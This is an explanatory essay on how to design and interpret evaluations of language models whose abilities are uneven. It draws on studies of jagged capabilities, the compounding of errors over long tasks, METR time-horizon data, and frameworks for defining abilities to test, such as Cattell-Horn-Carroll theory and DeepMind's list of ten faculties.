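# Testing language models for abilities that are hard to define: how to design and judge such evaluations when capabilities are uneven

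## What an uneven capability profile is and why it upsets testing

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, and during training it learns to answer questions, write software, translate and, in recent versions, interpret pictures. It produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating the probability of every possible next token and then picking one. The choice is usually partly random, so the model can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next.

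People find out what a language model can do mostly by giving it benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for marking the answers. The score is the number that the rule produces, usually the share of items the model got right. That share is called pass@1 when the model had a single try at each item.

A model with a pass@1 of 90% may get nine items in ten right every time and always fail the tenth, or it may get each item right 90% of the time. In the second case, it will finish a run of ten items without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A model's capability ceiling is the hardest thing it can do at least sometimes, and its reliability floor is how dependably it gets easy things right. A high ceiling nearly always comes with a high floor in people but often does not in language models, which is the main reason testing them is harder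 than it looks.

Jaggedness means a profile of strengths and weaknesses that is much more uneven than the human one, or very different from it. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, point out that people are uneven too, and that even the average of a whole population has peaks and valleys. They count a model as smooth if it has the same peaks and valleys as people, or if it beats people by the same margin at everything.

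A model can become stronger and less uneven at the same time. One comparison shows this by converting scores into standard deviations above or below a human average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 above average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, a gap of about three standard deviations. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above average, so its two results were much closer together. However, two tests are a thin basis for a profile, and the human group for the mathematics consisted of experts.

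### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

The observation that machine abilities are uneven is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that machines could be superhuman at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic, and that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation compared with perception. This became known as Moravec's paradox, and it gave people a usable rule of thumb, which was to expect machines to reason well and see badly. By 2020 the rule was already becoming less reliable. GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, could handle complex language tasks after seeing only a few examples, but Morris and colleagues recount that it was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

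A 2023 experiment with management consultants gave stronger evidence against the rule, because the limit of the model's abilities fell between tasks that look alike to a professional. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) worked with Boston Consulting Group and 758 of its consultants, about 7% of the firm's individual consultants. Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to continue without AI, to use GPT-4 (the most capable model available at the time), or to use GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts.

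About half of the consultants, 385 people, spent the main part of the experiment inventing a shoe for a neglected market, in 18 steps that ran from brainstorming to a press release. Consultants without GPT-4 completed 82% of the steps, while the two groups that had it completed 91% and 93% and worked about a quarter faster. On a scale from 1 to 10, human graders gave the unaided work an average of 4.4 and the assisted work 5.7 and 5.9.

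The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and a set of interview notes containing details that changed the answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% picked the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the introduction. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 handled the surface numbers correctly but missed the insight in the interviews, and consultants tended to follow it to the wrong conclusion. Graders who did not know the right answer nonetheless rated the assisted recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even among those that were wrong.

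The researchers tested the tasks beforehand and adjusted them until each sat on the intended side of what they called the "jagged technological frontier". Only one task sat outside it, so these numbers can't be read as a failure rate for consulting work. The April 2023 version of GPT-4 is also long out of date. The finding about the people still matters. Many of these highly trained professionals, working on familiar material with money at stake, could not tell that they should distrust the model on the second task.

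The now-standard phrase, "jagged intelligence", came a year later, as the title of a July 2024 post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. His examples were models that could solve complex mathematical problems but rated 9.11 as larger than 9.9, made senseless moves at tic-tac-toe, or counted only two letters "r" in "barrier". Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, credits Karpathy with the term and quotes his complaint about the successes and failures: "it’s not always obvious which is which". However, O'Toole (2026) reports in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Ethan Mollick, one of the consultant experiment's researchers, replied within three minutes to point out the earlier "jagged frontier", and that Karpathy wondered whether he had come across it before.

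Karpathy's examples are now old, but the pattern persists. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) counts OpenAI's progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases, among the year's successes. AI helped make that progress, and a computer checked the reasoning step by step. The paper's own test, by contrast, consists of items that most people find simple. One item shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but models from more than one company get it wrong. The mathematical progress and the counting error may have come from different models, but those models belong to the same generation.

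### Why a short test works for people and not for models

A school mathematics exam for sixteen-year-olds leaves out single-digit addition because a pupil who can solve a quadratic equation can be trusted to add 4 and 3. People who do well on one kind of mental task also tend to do well on others, so a score on one helps predict scores on the rest. These two regularities let examiners use a short test in place of a very long one.

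Take two invented test-takers, a person and a model, and give each of them twenty items at every level of two skills.

| Items (20 in each row) | Person: correct | Model: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra, easy | 20 | 17 |
| Algebra, medium | 16 | 19 |
| Algebra, hard | 9 | 18 |
| Counting objects in pictures, easy | 20 | 14 |
| Counting objects in pictures, medium | 17 | 11 |
| Counting objects in pictures, hard | 10 | 13 |
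| Total out of 120 | 92 | 92 |

Now suppose an examiner has time to test only hard algebra. The person scores 9 out of 20. The examiner predicts that the person will have no trouble with easy algebra and will do about as well on hard counting as on hard algebra. Both predictions are right, with scores of 20 and 10. The model scores 18 on hard algebra. By the same reasoning, it should score 20 on easy algebra, about 18 on hard counting and 20 on easy counting, but it scores 17, 13 and 14. The error on easy algebra is the smallest but may well do the most harm, because nobody who has seen the 18 will think to check easy algebra.

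Giving the whole test and reporting one total would not have helped either, because the totals are identical. And the whole test is expensive. One row of twenty items was enough to sketch the person, while the model needed all six. With ten skills at three levels each, the bill is 600 items instead of 20. (The table exaggerates a little. Models that do well on one benchmark do tend to do well on others, but the tendency is too loose to say which easy items a particular model will miss.)

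In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether success on hard items implies success on easy ones in real models. They studied 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM project. They used five kinds of item: sums with up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about the size and location of cities, science questions, and chores such as reformatting a schedule. Each item had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, the percentage of ordinary people expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scored about 18, for instance, and a sixteen-letter anagram about 97. The researchers worded each kind of item in 15 natural ways.

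Human difficulty was a decent guide on average, since models made more errors on items that people found harder. But errors persisted at almost every difficulty level, even the lowest. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was nearly perfect on easy items. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones.

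Zhou and colleagues also found that early models often avoided answering questions, while later ones were more likely to give a plausible but wrong answer. People checking the answers to difficult questions often overlooked these mistakes. Improvement can also mislead users about which tasks are safe to hand over. No one used models as calculators when they failed at "20 + 183", but people began to once models could add fifty-digit numbers. A model might then get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong while answering "3913 + 92 =" correctly.

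That harm depends on what people conclude from what they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured those conclusions directly in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* In their framework, people choose which questions to send to a model. If h(x|f) is the probability that a user sends question x to model f, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 when the model's answer f(x) is right and 0 when it is wrong, the performance the user gets is the sum of h(x|f) · t(x, f(x)) over all questions. The model therefore affects performance both through its answers and through what the user believes it can do, which influences the questions they send.

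A model can do at least as well as another on every question and still serve its user worse. Vafa and colleagues give an example in which one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who judges the first model correctly sends it only arithmetic and gets no errors. The same user sees the second model handle multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do all of mathematics, and sends it everything. If the questions are divided evenly among the three subjects, a third of the answers are wrong.

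An online survey tested how people generalise from one model answer to another, using 16,347 questions from 79 existing benchmark tasks. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, their revisions were regular enough that a small language model trained on the survey could predict them fairly well. It gave a revision a higher probability after a wrong answer (0.46) than after a right one (0.32). Some of its predictions also resembled the inferences people make from school exams. Failing a basic question about colour lowered the expectation for a complex chemistry question, while answering the basic question correctly barely changed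 it.

The researchers then compared these expectations with the actual answers of eight models. For a user who relies on a model whenever success seems more likely than not, GPT-4 matched expectations best (0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1) and Alpaca, a small model, matched them worst (0.466). For a cautious user who demands 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last (0.379) and Alpaca first (0.392). This reversal is suggestive, but a difference of 0.013 on 500 sampled pairs of questions is small, and this comparison used a trained predictor in place of people. The finding about how people generalise rests on much more data than the ranking of models does.

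Both 2024 papers describe models that few people still use, and errors on easy questions have since become much rarer. On *Humanity’s First Exam*, the five best models of 2026 got 96% to 98% of the items right on a single try, but only 85.8% on average when Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently. Each item grew out of a question that some model had already failed, which makes the items a hard sample of easy questions, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) found a different kind of unreliability when it ran twelve models three times each as tools for automating medical assessment. Several made no mistakes when they finished the job but failed to finish it on another run, so a test based on a single good run would have ranked them among the best.

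### Two small models with jagged abilities

It is difficult to say why a large commercial model learns a hard task but misses an easy one, because outsiders rarely know what was in its training data or what it computes on the way to an answer. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 avoid this problem by training tiny models on artificial tasks in which everything is known.

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, used the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. A conventional algorithm solved a million random boards, and Bhatia wrote each solution as a sentence, with 16 tokens for the starting board, then one for each tile moved, then a full stop. A small GPT (the type of network behind ChatGPT) learned to continue these sentences. It failed on two of 3,000 new boards. There are more than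 ten trillion possible boards, so it cannot have memorised the answers.

Then Bhatia gave the network a board one move away from solved. It made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that could not move, and lost. It lost in the same way on a board already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

Bhatia's explanation is that random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million boards would probably contain none of these easy ones. Every training solution does pass through a position one move from solved. The training data therefore included such positions a million times as the end of a long sequence of moves, but almost never written out as starting boards. What the network learned from the move sequences did not carry over to the starting boards.

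*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) gives reasons to think that gaps in training data only partly explain uneven capabilities. In the paper's task, a network reads a "board" of four records, each of which puts a weight into one of five slots. Only slot 1 determines the board's type, which is low if the slot's total is 12 or less, high if it is 24 or more, and neutral otherwise. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board is low with probability 1/2, neutral with probability 1/4 and high with probability 1/4. When it is on, the probabilities of low and high are swapped. The network has to predict these probabilities with no explicit information about the totals or the switch.

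The network learned the totals selectively. After training, a simple classifier could recover the slot 1 total from the network's internal numbers on 97–98% of boards. For the other four slots, which the task never uses, its success rate fell from 24–37% before training to 5–10% after. When Tsiokos changed the task so that every slot mattered, all five totals became recoverable.

On the usual measure, these networks did very well, with an average error less than a thirtieth of the limit that Tsiokos had set in advance. But on sequences of boards built to probe the switch, the worst error was about 0.25, measured as half the summed differences between the predicted and true probabilities. The two sets of probabilities that the network must switch between are exactly that far apart, so the error was as large as if the network had the switch backwards. Tsiokos checked a later batch of three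 networks on all 24,435 possible boards, and they assigned 58, 328 and 87 boards respectively to the wrong category. Of these, 57, 289 and 87 had slot 1 totals within one unit of a cutoff, and the rest were just below that range. Testing boards near the cutoffs finds these errors at once, while a random sample of boards will seldom include many of them.

More training data of the missing kind did not reliably fix this. Adding boards at the cutoffs did not consistently correct the misreadings, and after Tsiokos added long sequences, none of the nine networks that saw only the records met every criterion. How information reached the prediction also mattered. Some networks had learned to report the totals mostly correctly as a separate output, yet still misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. Feeding that output into the prediction, with the same training data, reduced the misreadings to 117, 43 and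 39. These results come from networks with about 40,000 adjustable numbers, three networks per condition, so they show what can happen but are not a diagnosis of GPT-4 or Gemini. Even at that size, several networks that received the exact totals as input still failed a criterion, and Tsiokos could locate the failures but not explain them.

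## Deciding whether a separate test is needed

If a model's known scores are a poor guide to its other abilities, the obvious remedy is to test those abilities directly. But this takes a lot of work, and there is no end to the abilities one might test. Whether a separate test is worthwhile depends on what existing tests leave out and how people would use the result.

### What developers' own tests leave out

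Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) attribute much of the unevenness of language models to their training data, which record what people did but seldom how they came to do it. A published proof, for example, leaves out how the mathematician noticed that another approach wasn't working and dropped it. The researchers use "cognitive dark matter" to mean mental functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Their list consists of metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, abductive reasoning (forming a new explanation from observations), social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

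In one example, the researchers asked GPT-5.1 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten times each, to build a web page with three chess puzzles in which the player can give checkmate in one move. They graded whether the page worked (the board appeared and the pieces could move) separately from whether the chess was correct (the positions were legal and the solutions were checkmate). The models kept returning to strategies that had failed, despite clear feedback. In further sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the researchers corrected it repeatedly in the hope of prompting a different approach, but never got one. These sessions were informal, so they illustrate a lack of flexibility but do not measure it.

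To see whether developers measure such abilities, Mineault and colleagues collected the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They chose launch documents because developers tune their models to do well on the benchmarks reported there. They used an existing scheme that sorts mental functions into three tiers by how far AI has progressed on them. GPT-5.2 listed the functions each benchmark requires, and the researchers assigned the benchmark to the tier of its highest-tier function. Nearly all the benchmarks fell in the middle tier. The researchers name only two clear cases in the top tier, about 5% of the total: ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles whose rules the solver has to discover, and τ²-bench, which tests customer support.

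The labelling is the weak point of this survey. The researchers had GPT-5.2 repeat it 50 times, which tests the model's consistency but not its accuracy, since it can mislabel a benchmark the same way every time. Having two people label the 37 benchmarks independently would have been a better check and taken little work. Part of the result also follows from how the tiers are defined, because a function that AI has made little progress on is likely to have few benchmarks.

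Launch documents also cover only a small part of all testing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gave models a card-sorting test that psychologists use to measure flexibility. The test-taker must work out the sorting rule from feedback, and the rule changes without warning. On the easy version, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each completed six rules and almost never kept using an old one (perseveration rates of 1% and 0%). Grok 4.1 Fast completed one rule on average and had a perseveration rate of 32%. So tests of flexibility exist, and some models pass them. Claude Sonnet 4 also passed, with a rate of 1%, which is hard to reconcile with Claude Code's behaviour over the chess puzzles. The two cases may have involved different Claude models, but a good card-sorting score doesn't seem to guarantee flexibility in a programming job.

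METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides better evidence that existing scores miss something. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's usual software tasks. Models continued to improve exponentially on some of the work. But when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer marks the answers, as in coding and mathematics, but can't easily do so when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm.

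### How small errors add up

A weakness at something simple may do little harm in a single question but a lot in a long task. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake makes the result wrong. If the errors are independent, the model finishes correctly with probability p^n.

| Chance of getting a step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
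| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on most benchmarks, yet it makes a hundred-step task feasible.

The formula also makes a testable prediction. At 99% per step, a model gets through 69 steps half of the time and 22 steps 80% of the time. The ratio of the shorter length to the longer is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, for any p. METR measures the corresponding lengths for real models, using a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people first do the tasks, and the time they take serves as each task's length. METR then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures and reads off the length at which the model should succeed 50% of the time (t50) or 80% of the time (t80).

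Mineault and colleagues found that the ratio of the two lengths, t80/t50, averaged 0.19 for models released after GPT-4 and was about 0.04 for people. A constant risk of failure would produce a ratio of 0.32. They described these differences with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/τ)^k), where τ sets the overall scale. The risk of failing stays constant throughout the task when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1.

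| | k | t80/t50 | t80, if t50 is 90 minutes | t50, if t80 is 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 1 | 0.32 | 29 minutes | 3 hours |
| Recent models | 0.68 | 0.19 | 17 minutes | 5 hours |
| People | 0.36 | 0.043 | 4 minutes | 23 hours |

The last column makes people look better than models. If a person and a model both succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, the person has an even chance at a task of almost a day, and the model only at one of about five hours. But the t80 column comes from the same curves and makes people look worse than models, so the last column alone doesn't show that people notice and repair their mistakes while a model's mistakes accumulate. Ord points out in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that when 50% horizons are equal, people do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones, so a low k is neither good nor bad in itself.

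The human figure is also doubtful. It rests on two points, a success rate of 50% at about 90 minutes and 20% at 16 hours. Extended to shorter tasks, the curve implies that skilled professionals fail a fifth of four-minute tasks, which is hard to believe. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explains that its human testers often failed for irrelevant reasons. Such failures would lower the success rate on short tasks and make human success appear to fall more slowly with task length than it really does.

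The philosopher Ord had proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate, but he withdrew the idea in February 2026 because of an analysis by Hamilton (2026). Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter k below 1 for every model, which means that the risk of failing falls as a task goes on. The k values cluster around 0.6 and have changed little over the years. Newer models do better because their risk of failing is lower than that of older models at every point in a task.

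Declining risk doesn't necessarily mean that models recover from errors, because their failures may be concentrated in certain tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, whose t50 was 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model fails early in tasks it can't do and rarely in the others, the average risk falls with time even if the model never corrects a mistake.

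*PotARCin* (2026) shows how inaccurate such clustering can make the simple formula. It scored models on five aspects of each visual puzzle. GPT-5.4 scored between 74% and 85% on each aspect, and multiplying the five scores gives 34.0%, but the model got all five right on 46.6% of the puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of getting all five right was 18 percentage points higher than the product of its scores, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 7 points higher.

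So p^n is too pessimistic about tasks whose errors come in clusters. Simple steps are still worth testing, because nobody knows how reliable models are on short tasks. Suppose a model has a t50 of two hours and k is 0.6. On the Weibull curve, the longest task it can do 99% of the time is then about six seconds long. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better, and Ord notes that it gives a length about 20 times as long. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Yet 99% is the sort of reliability people need before they leave a model to work alone. A large set of short, simple items can establish it, at least for the ability the items need, while tests of long tasks can't.

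### Knowing where a model is unreliable

A company may know that a model has weak spots without knowing where they are. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) works out the effect of this ignorance. It compares a model to a bridge whose pylons are the things the model knows. If the spans between pylons alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average length of the span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

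In the mathematical version, tasks lie along a line, and the points where the model has the correct answer fall on it at random, with an average of λ per unit of length. The model interpolates between these points, and its average squared error in a gap of length X is X/6. Gaps average 1/λ in length, but a random task is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, so the gap around it averages 2/λ. The average squared error a user encounters is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap length.

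Relying on the model for a task gives the user a benefit of 1 − error/q, compared with 0 for not using it. The threshold q is the error at which the model stops being worth using, so it is small when mistakes are serious. Gans's main result is that a user who can't tell where the model is reliable should adopt it only if q is at least 1/(3λ). With λ = 1 and q = 0.25, the first estimate of the error (0.17) looks acceptable, but the error the user encounters averages 0.33, so relying on the model gives an average benefit of −0.33 per task. By Gans's formula, a user who can see the expected error beforehand and skips tasks where it exceeds q gains about 0.26 per task from the same model.

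A better model would still have this problem. Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker would still spend 80% of the time on the 4-metre spans.

Gans offers a theory without measurements, and the inspection paradox is the weaker half of it. The doubling appears only if an evaluator gives every gap equal weight, whatever its length. A benchmark that samples tasks as users meet them would get the average right. Gans also assumes that tasks fall evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about subjects that are common in the training data, long gaps matter less. The difference between the two users is more robust because it doesn't depend on the exact size of the error. An overall score can't put the first user in the second's position, but a score for a particular ability can help if users can recognise which of their tasks need that ability.

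### Objections

Developers often fix a failure soon after it becomes famous, so a test may be obsolete by the time it is ready. For example, Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, one of the two top-tier benchmarks in the survey, though only 30.2% on its successor, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). But weaknesses can also get worse as models improve. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that measured counting capacity fell from 622 to 133 over three successive releases of Claude Opus, while scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose. The two later releases even failed a basic task with four objects. This is one family of models, so it may not be typical, but the rising scores alone would not have revealed the decline. The risk of obsolescence does rule out building a test around a single well-known failure. A test that covers a whole ability has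 still been useful if developers respond by improving that ability.

A bare model's weaknesses can still matter when the finished product is designed to cover them, for example with a calculator to do the sums or a second model to check the first. The model has to identify when it needs the calculator, and Mineault and colleagues cite a series of studies in which models overestimate their own abilities. Anyone deploying a system should certainly test the complete system. Morris and colleagues accept that tools can change performance substantially, for people as well as for models, and suggest measuring both the model and the complete system.

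Using a second model as a checker helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's. Suppose the first model gets 10% of items wrong and the checker misses a tenth of those errors. Then 1% of all items remain wrong. But if 40% of the errors come from a blind spot the two models share, the checker misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, leaving 4.6% of items wrong. Shared blind spots are a real possibility, since models from more than one company miscount the same coffee mugs.

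Some critics object to the word "simple". Counting mugs is simple for people because of how human eyes and brains work, and it need not be simple for a very different system. Morris and colleagues agree that jaggedness is "inherently anthropocentric", but they keep the human comparison because many safety and usability problems arise from the differences between people and models. Supervision is one example, because people judge a model by expectations they formed from dealing with other people.

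Comparing models against a list of human mental abilities, however, can distract testers from skills that models have and people lack. Morris and colleagues also warn that, without further validation, a strength or weakness on such a list may not carry over to practical work.

The most serious objection is that a system may transform research while still failing odd puzzles. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's own work. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence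 that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't retrace the reasoning.

In this kind of research, a model's best results often matter more than its reliability. Someone has to find a proof only once, and if a computer can check it, a model that fails 99 times in 100 may still be very valuable. A forecaster who wants to know how soon AI will transform a science should therefore look at its best results and can ignore its failures at simple tasks. It is less clear that the forecaster can also ignore a model's judgment, because designing evaluations is itself part of AI research, and METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that may be because human researchers still supply the judgment.

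### Three questions before building

Given these objections, the case for a separate test is strong when people plan to rely on a model without checking its work, but weak when they need only an occasional success. A designer can tell which situation applies by asking what decision the score will change.

Suppose a company wants a model to handle its booking requests but worries that when customers change their minds partway through a conversation, the model will carry out the original instruction. Having a person review a request costs $1, and an uncaught mistake costs $40. If reviewers catch every mistake, review saves money when the model gets more than 2.5% of requests wrong, or one in 40. If a small trial has already put the error rate between 6% and 10%, the company should have people review the requests, and a new test would not change that decision. If the trial instead gives a range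 of 0.5% to 5%, a test could show whether review is worth paying for.

The next step is to find the closest existing test. The company could consider the card-sorting test, or τ²-bench, which at least involves customers. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) offers 820 problems that each require several mental operations at once, such as satisfying constraints and keeping track of a changing situation. That resembles real work, but a wrong answer doesn't by itself show which operation failed. A designer who can't yet name the ability might start with an existing list, such as the ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026).

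The company can run two or three models on the closest existing benchmark and on 50 of its own past conversations, then compare the results. If the benchmark ranks the models differently than the conversations do, it is measuring something else. Even if the rankings match, the benchmark may not show whether the best model's error rate on bookings is 1% or 4%, which the company needs to know.

Finally, before running the test, the designer should write down what result would show that the model has the ability. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2.5%, the company needs 119 randomly chosen requests without a mistake (0.975^119 is just under 5%). The test also needs conversations in which nothing changes and a needless question counts as an error. Otherwise, a model could pass without ever noticing a change of mind, by asking every customer to confirm every detail three times.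 If no score would persuade the company to let the model work alone, it should keep the reviewers and skip the test.

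## Turning a vague ability into something testable

The booking company might say it wants a "flexible" model. Two test designers could build unrelated tests from that word, one about switching between languages and the other about customers who change their minds. "Common sense" and "self-awareness" are even vaguer. Before writing any test items, a designer needs to define the construct, the particular ability the test should measure, clearly enough that two people would agree on which behaviour counts. Designers can look for constructs in research on human abilities, lists of abilities made for AI, or collections of model failures.

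### Theories of human ability

The best-known classification of human abilities is Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Its categories were inferred from correlations between test scores. For example, if people with large vocabularies also tend to read well, but are only slightly better than others at rotating shapes in their heads, then vocabulary and reading probably rely on a shared ability that shape rotation doesn't.

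Factor analysis makes this reasoning quantitative by looking for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations among many tests. A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. With a single factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If some tests correlate much more strongly than the product of their loadings, the analyst adds another factor.

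In the 1940s Cattell separated fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) from crystallised intelligence (using what one has learned), and Horn later added abilities such as visual and auditory processing. Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results for a 1993 book. He arranged the abilities he found in three layers, with dozens of narrow ones at the bottom, eight broad ones above them and one general ability at the top. Other researchers then merged the two schemes.

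A designer who starts from CHC can draw on decades of existing tests for abilities that are distinct in people, in that someone can be strong in one and weak in another. *A Definition of AGI*, for example, derives the ten components of its score from CHC's broad abilities.

However, the factors describe how people differ from one another. Nearly every adult can count six mugs, so scores on that task hardly vary, and factor analysis can't find an ability in scores that don't vary. Models sometimes lack these nearly universal skills.

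Differences between models also have their own causes, such as size and training data. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) cites factor analyses of model scores that found only a few dimensions, or even one. These results are compatible with jaggedness, because a model's odd failures on particular items mostly fall in the part of the scores that the factors don't explain. But they don't support the idea that CHC's broad abilities are separate in models.

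Finally, a task may test a different ability in a model than in a person. Repeating a string of digits tests a person's short-term memory, but a language model still has the digits in its input when it answers, so the task is mostly copying.

### DeepMind's list of ten abilities

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a list of ten faculties. These also come from research on people, but the researchers define each one by what a system can accomplish, not by how it does so. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning, inhibition and flexibility. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The researchers don't divide memory into short-term and long-term, because that division reflects how human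 brains work. They do include the direct perception of text, which people lack because they have to see, hear or touch words.

The proposed protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, with private items and an independent audit. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

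The main advantage of such a list is that it includes abilities a designer might otherwise overlook because nobody has complained about them yet. But the researchers acknowledge that some abilities could fit in more than one category. They note that some psychologists count the control of one's own thinking as an executive function, and that knowledge of one's own limits could simply be a kind of world knowledge.

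Burnell and colleagues found that existing tests had the largest gaps in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, therefore offered $200,000 in prizes for new benchmarks of these five abilities and accepted entries from March 17 to April 16.

The entries show how much a designer still has to decide after choosing an ability from the list. On the executive functions track, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) tested planning with shift schedules, for which a computer can calculate the best answer. The track's winner, Turn Bench, consists of simple turn-based games in which the goal or the rules may change partway through. A model could be excellent at scheduling but very bad at noticing when the goal changes. One of Turn Bench's two creators concedes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning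 a DeepMind hackathon)* that the benchmark does not closely resemble real use and has not been shown to give stable results when the prompt changes. The human comparison group consisted of five people, who all found the games trivial.

The metacognition track was just as varied. *Prajna-Bench* (2026) gave seven models 100 items each and combined several sub-scores into a total. No model's total reached 0.6. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also relays complaints from an online forum that AI had written another of the winning entries. Even if AI did write that entry, this wouldn't show whether its items measure what they should.

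### Collected failures

A designer can also start without a theory, collect questions that models get wrong and sort them into skills afterwards. *Humanity's First Exam* started from such questions, and Google DeepMind is seeking more through a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

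This approach is appealing because every item begins with a mistake a model has actually made. But the mistakes are hard to sort because a wrong answer could have several causes. A model that miscounts the mugs without steam may have failed to see the steam, lost count, overlooked the word "no", or included mugs from the back row, so a designer who files the item under "counting" is guessing.

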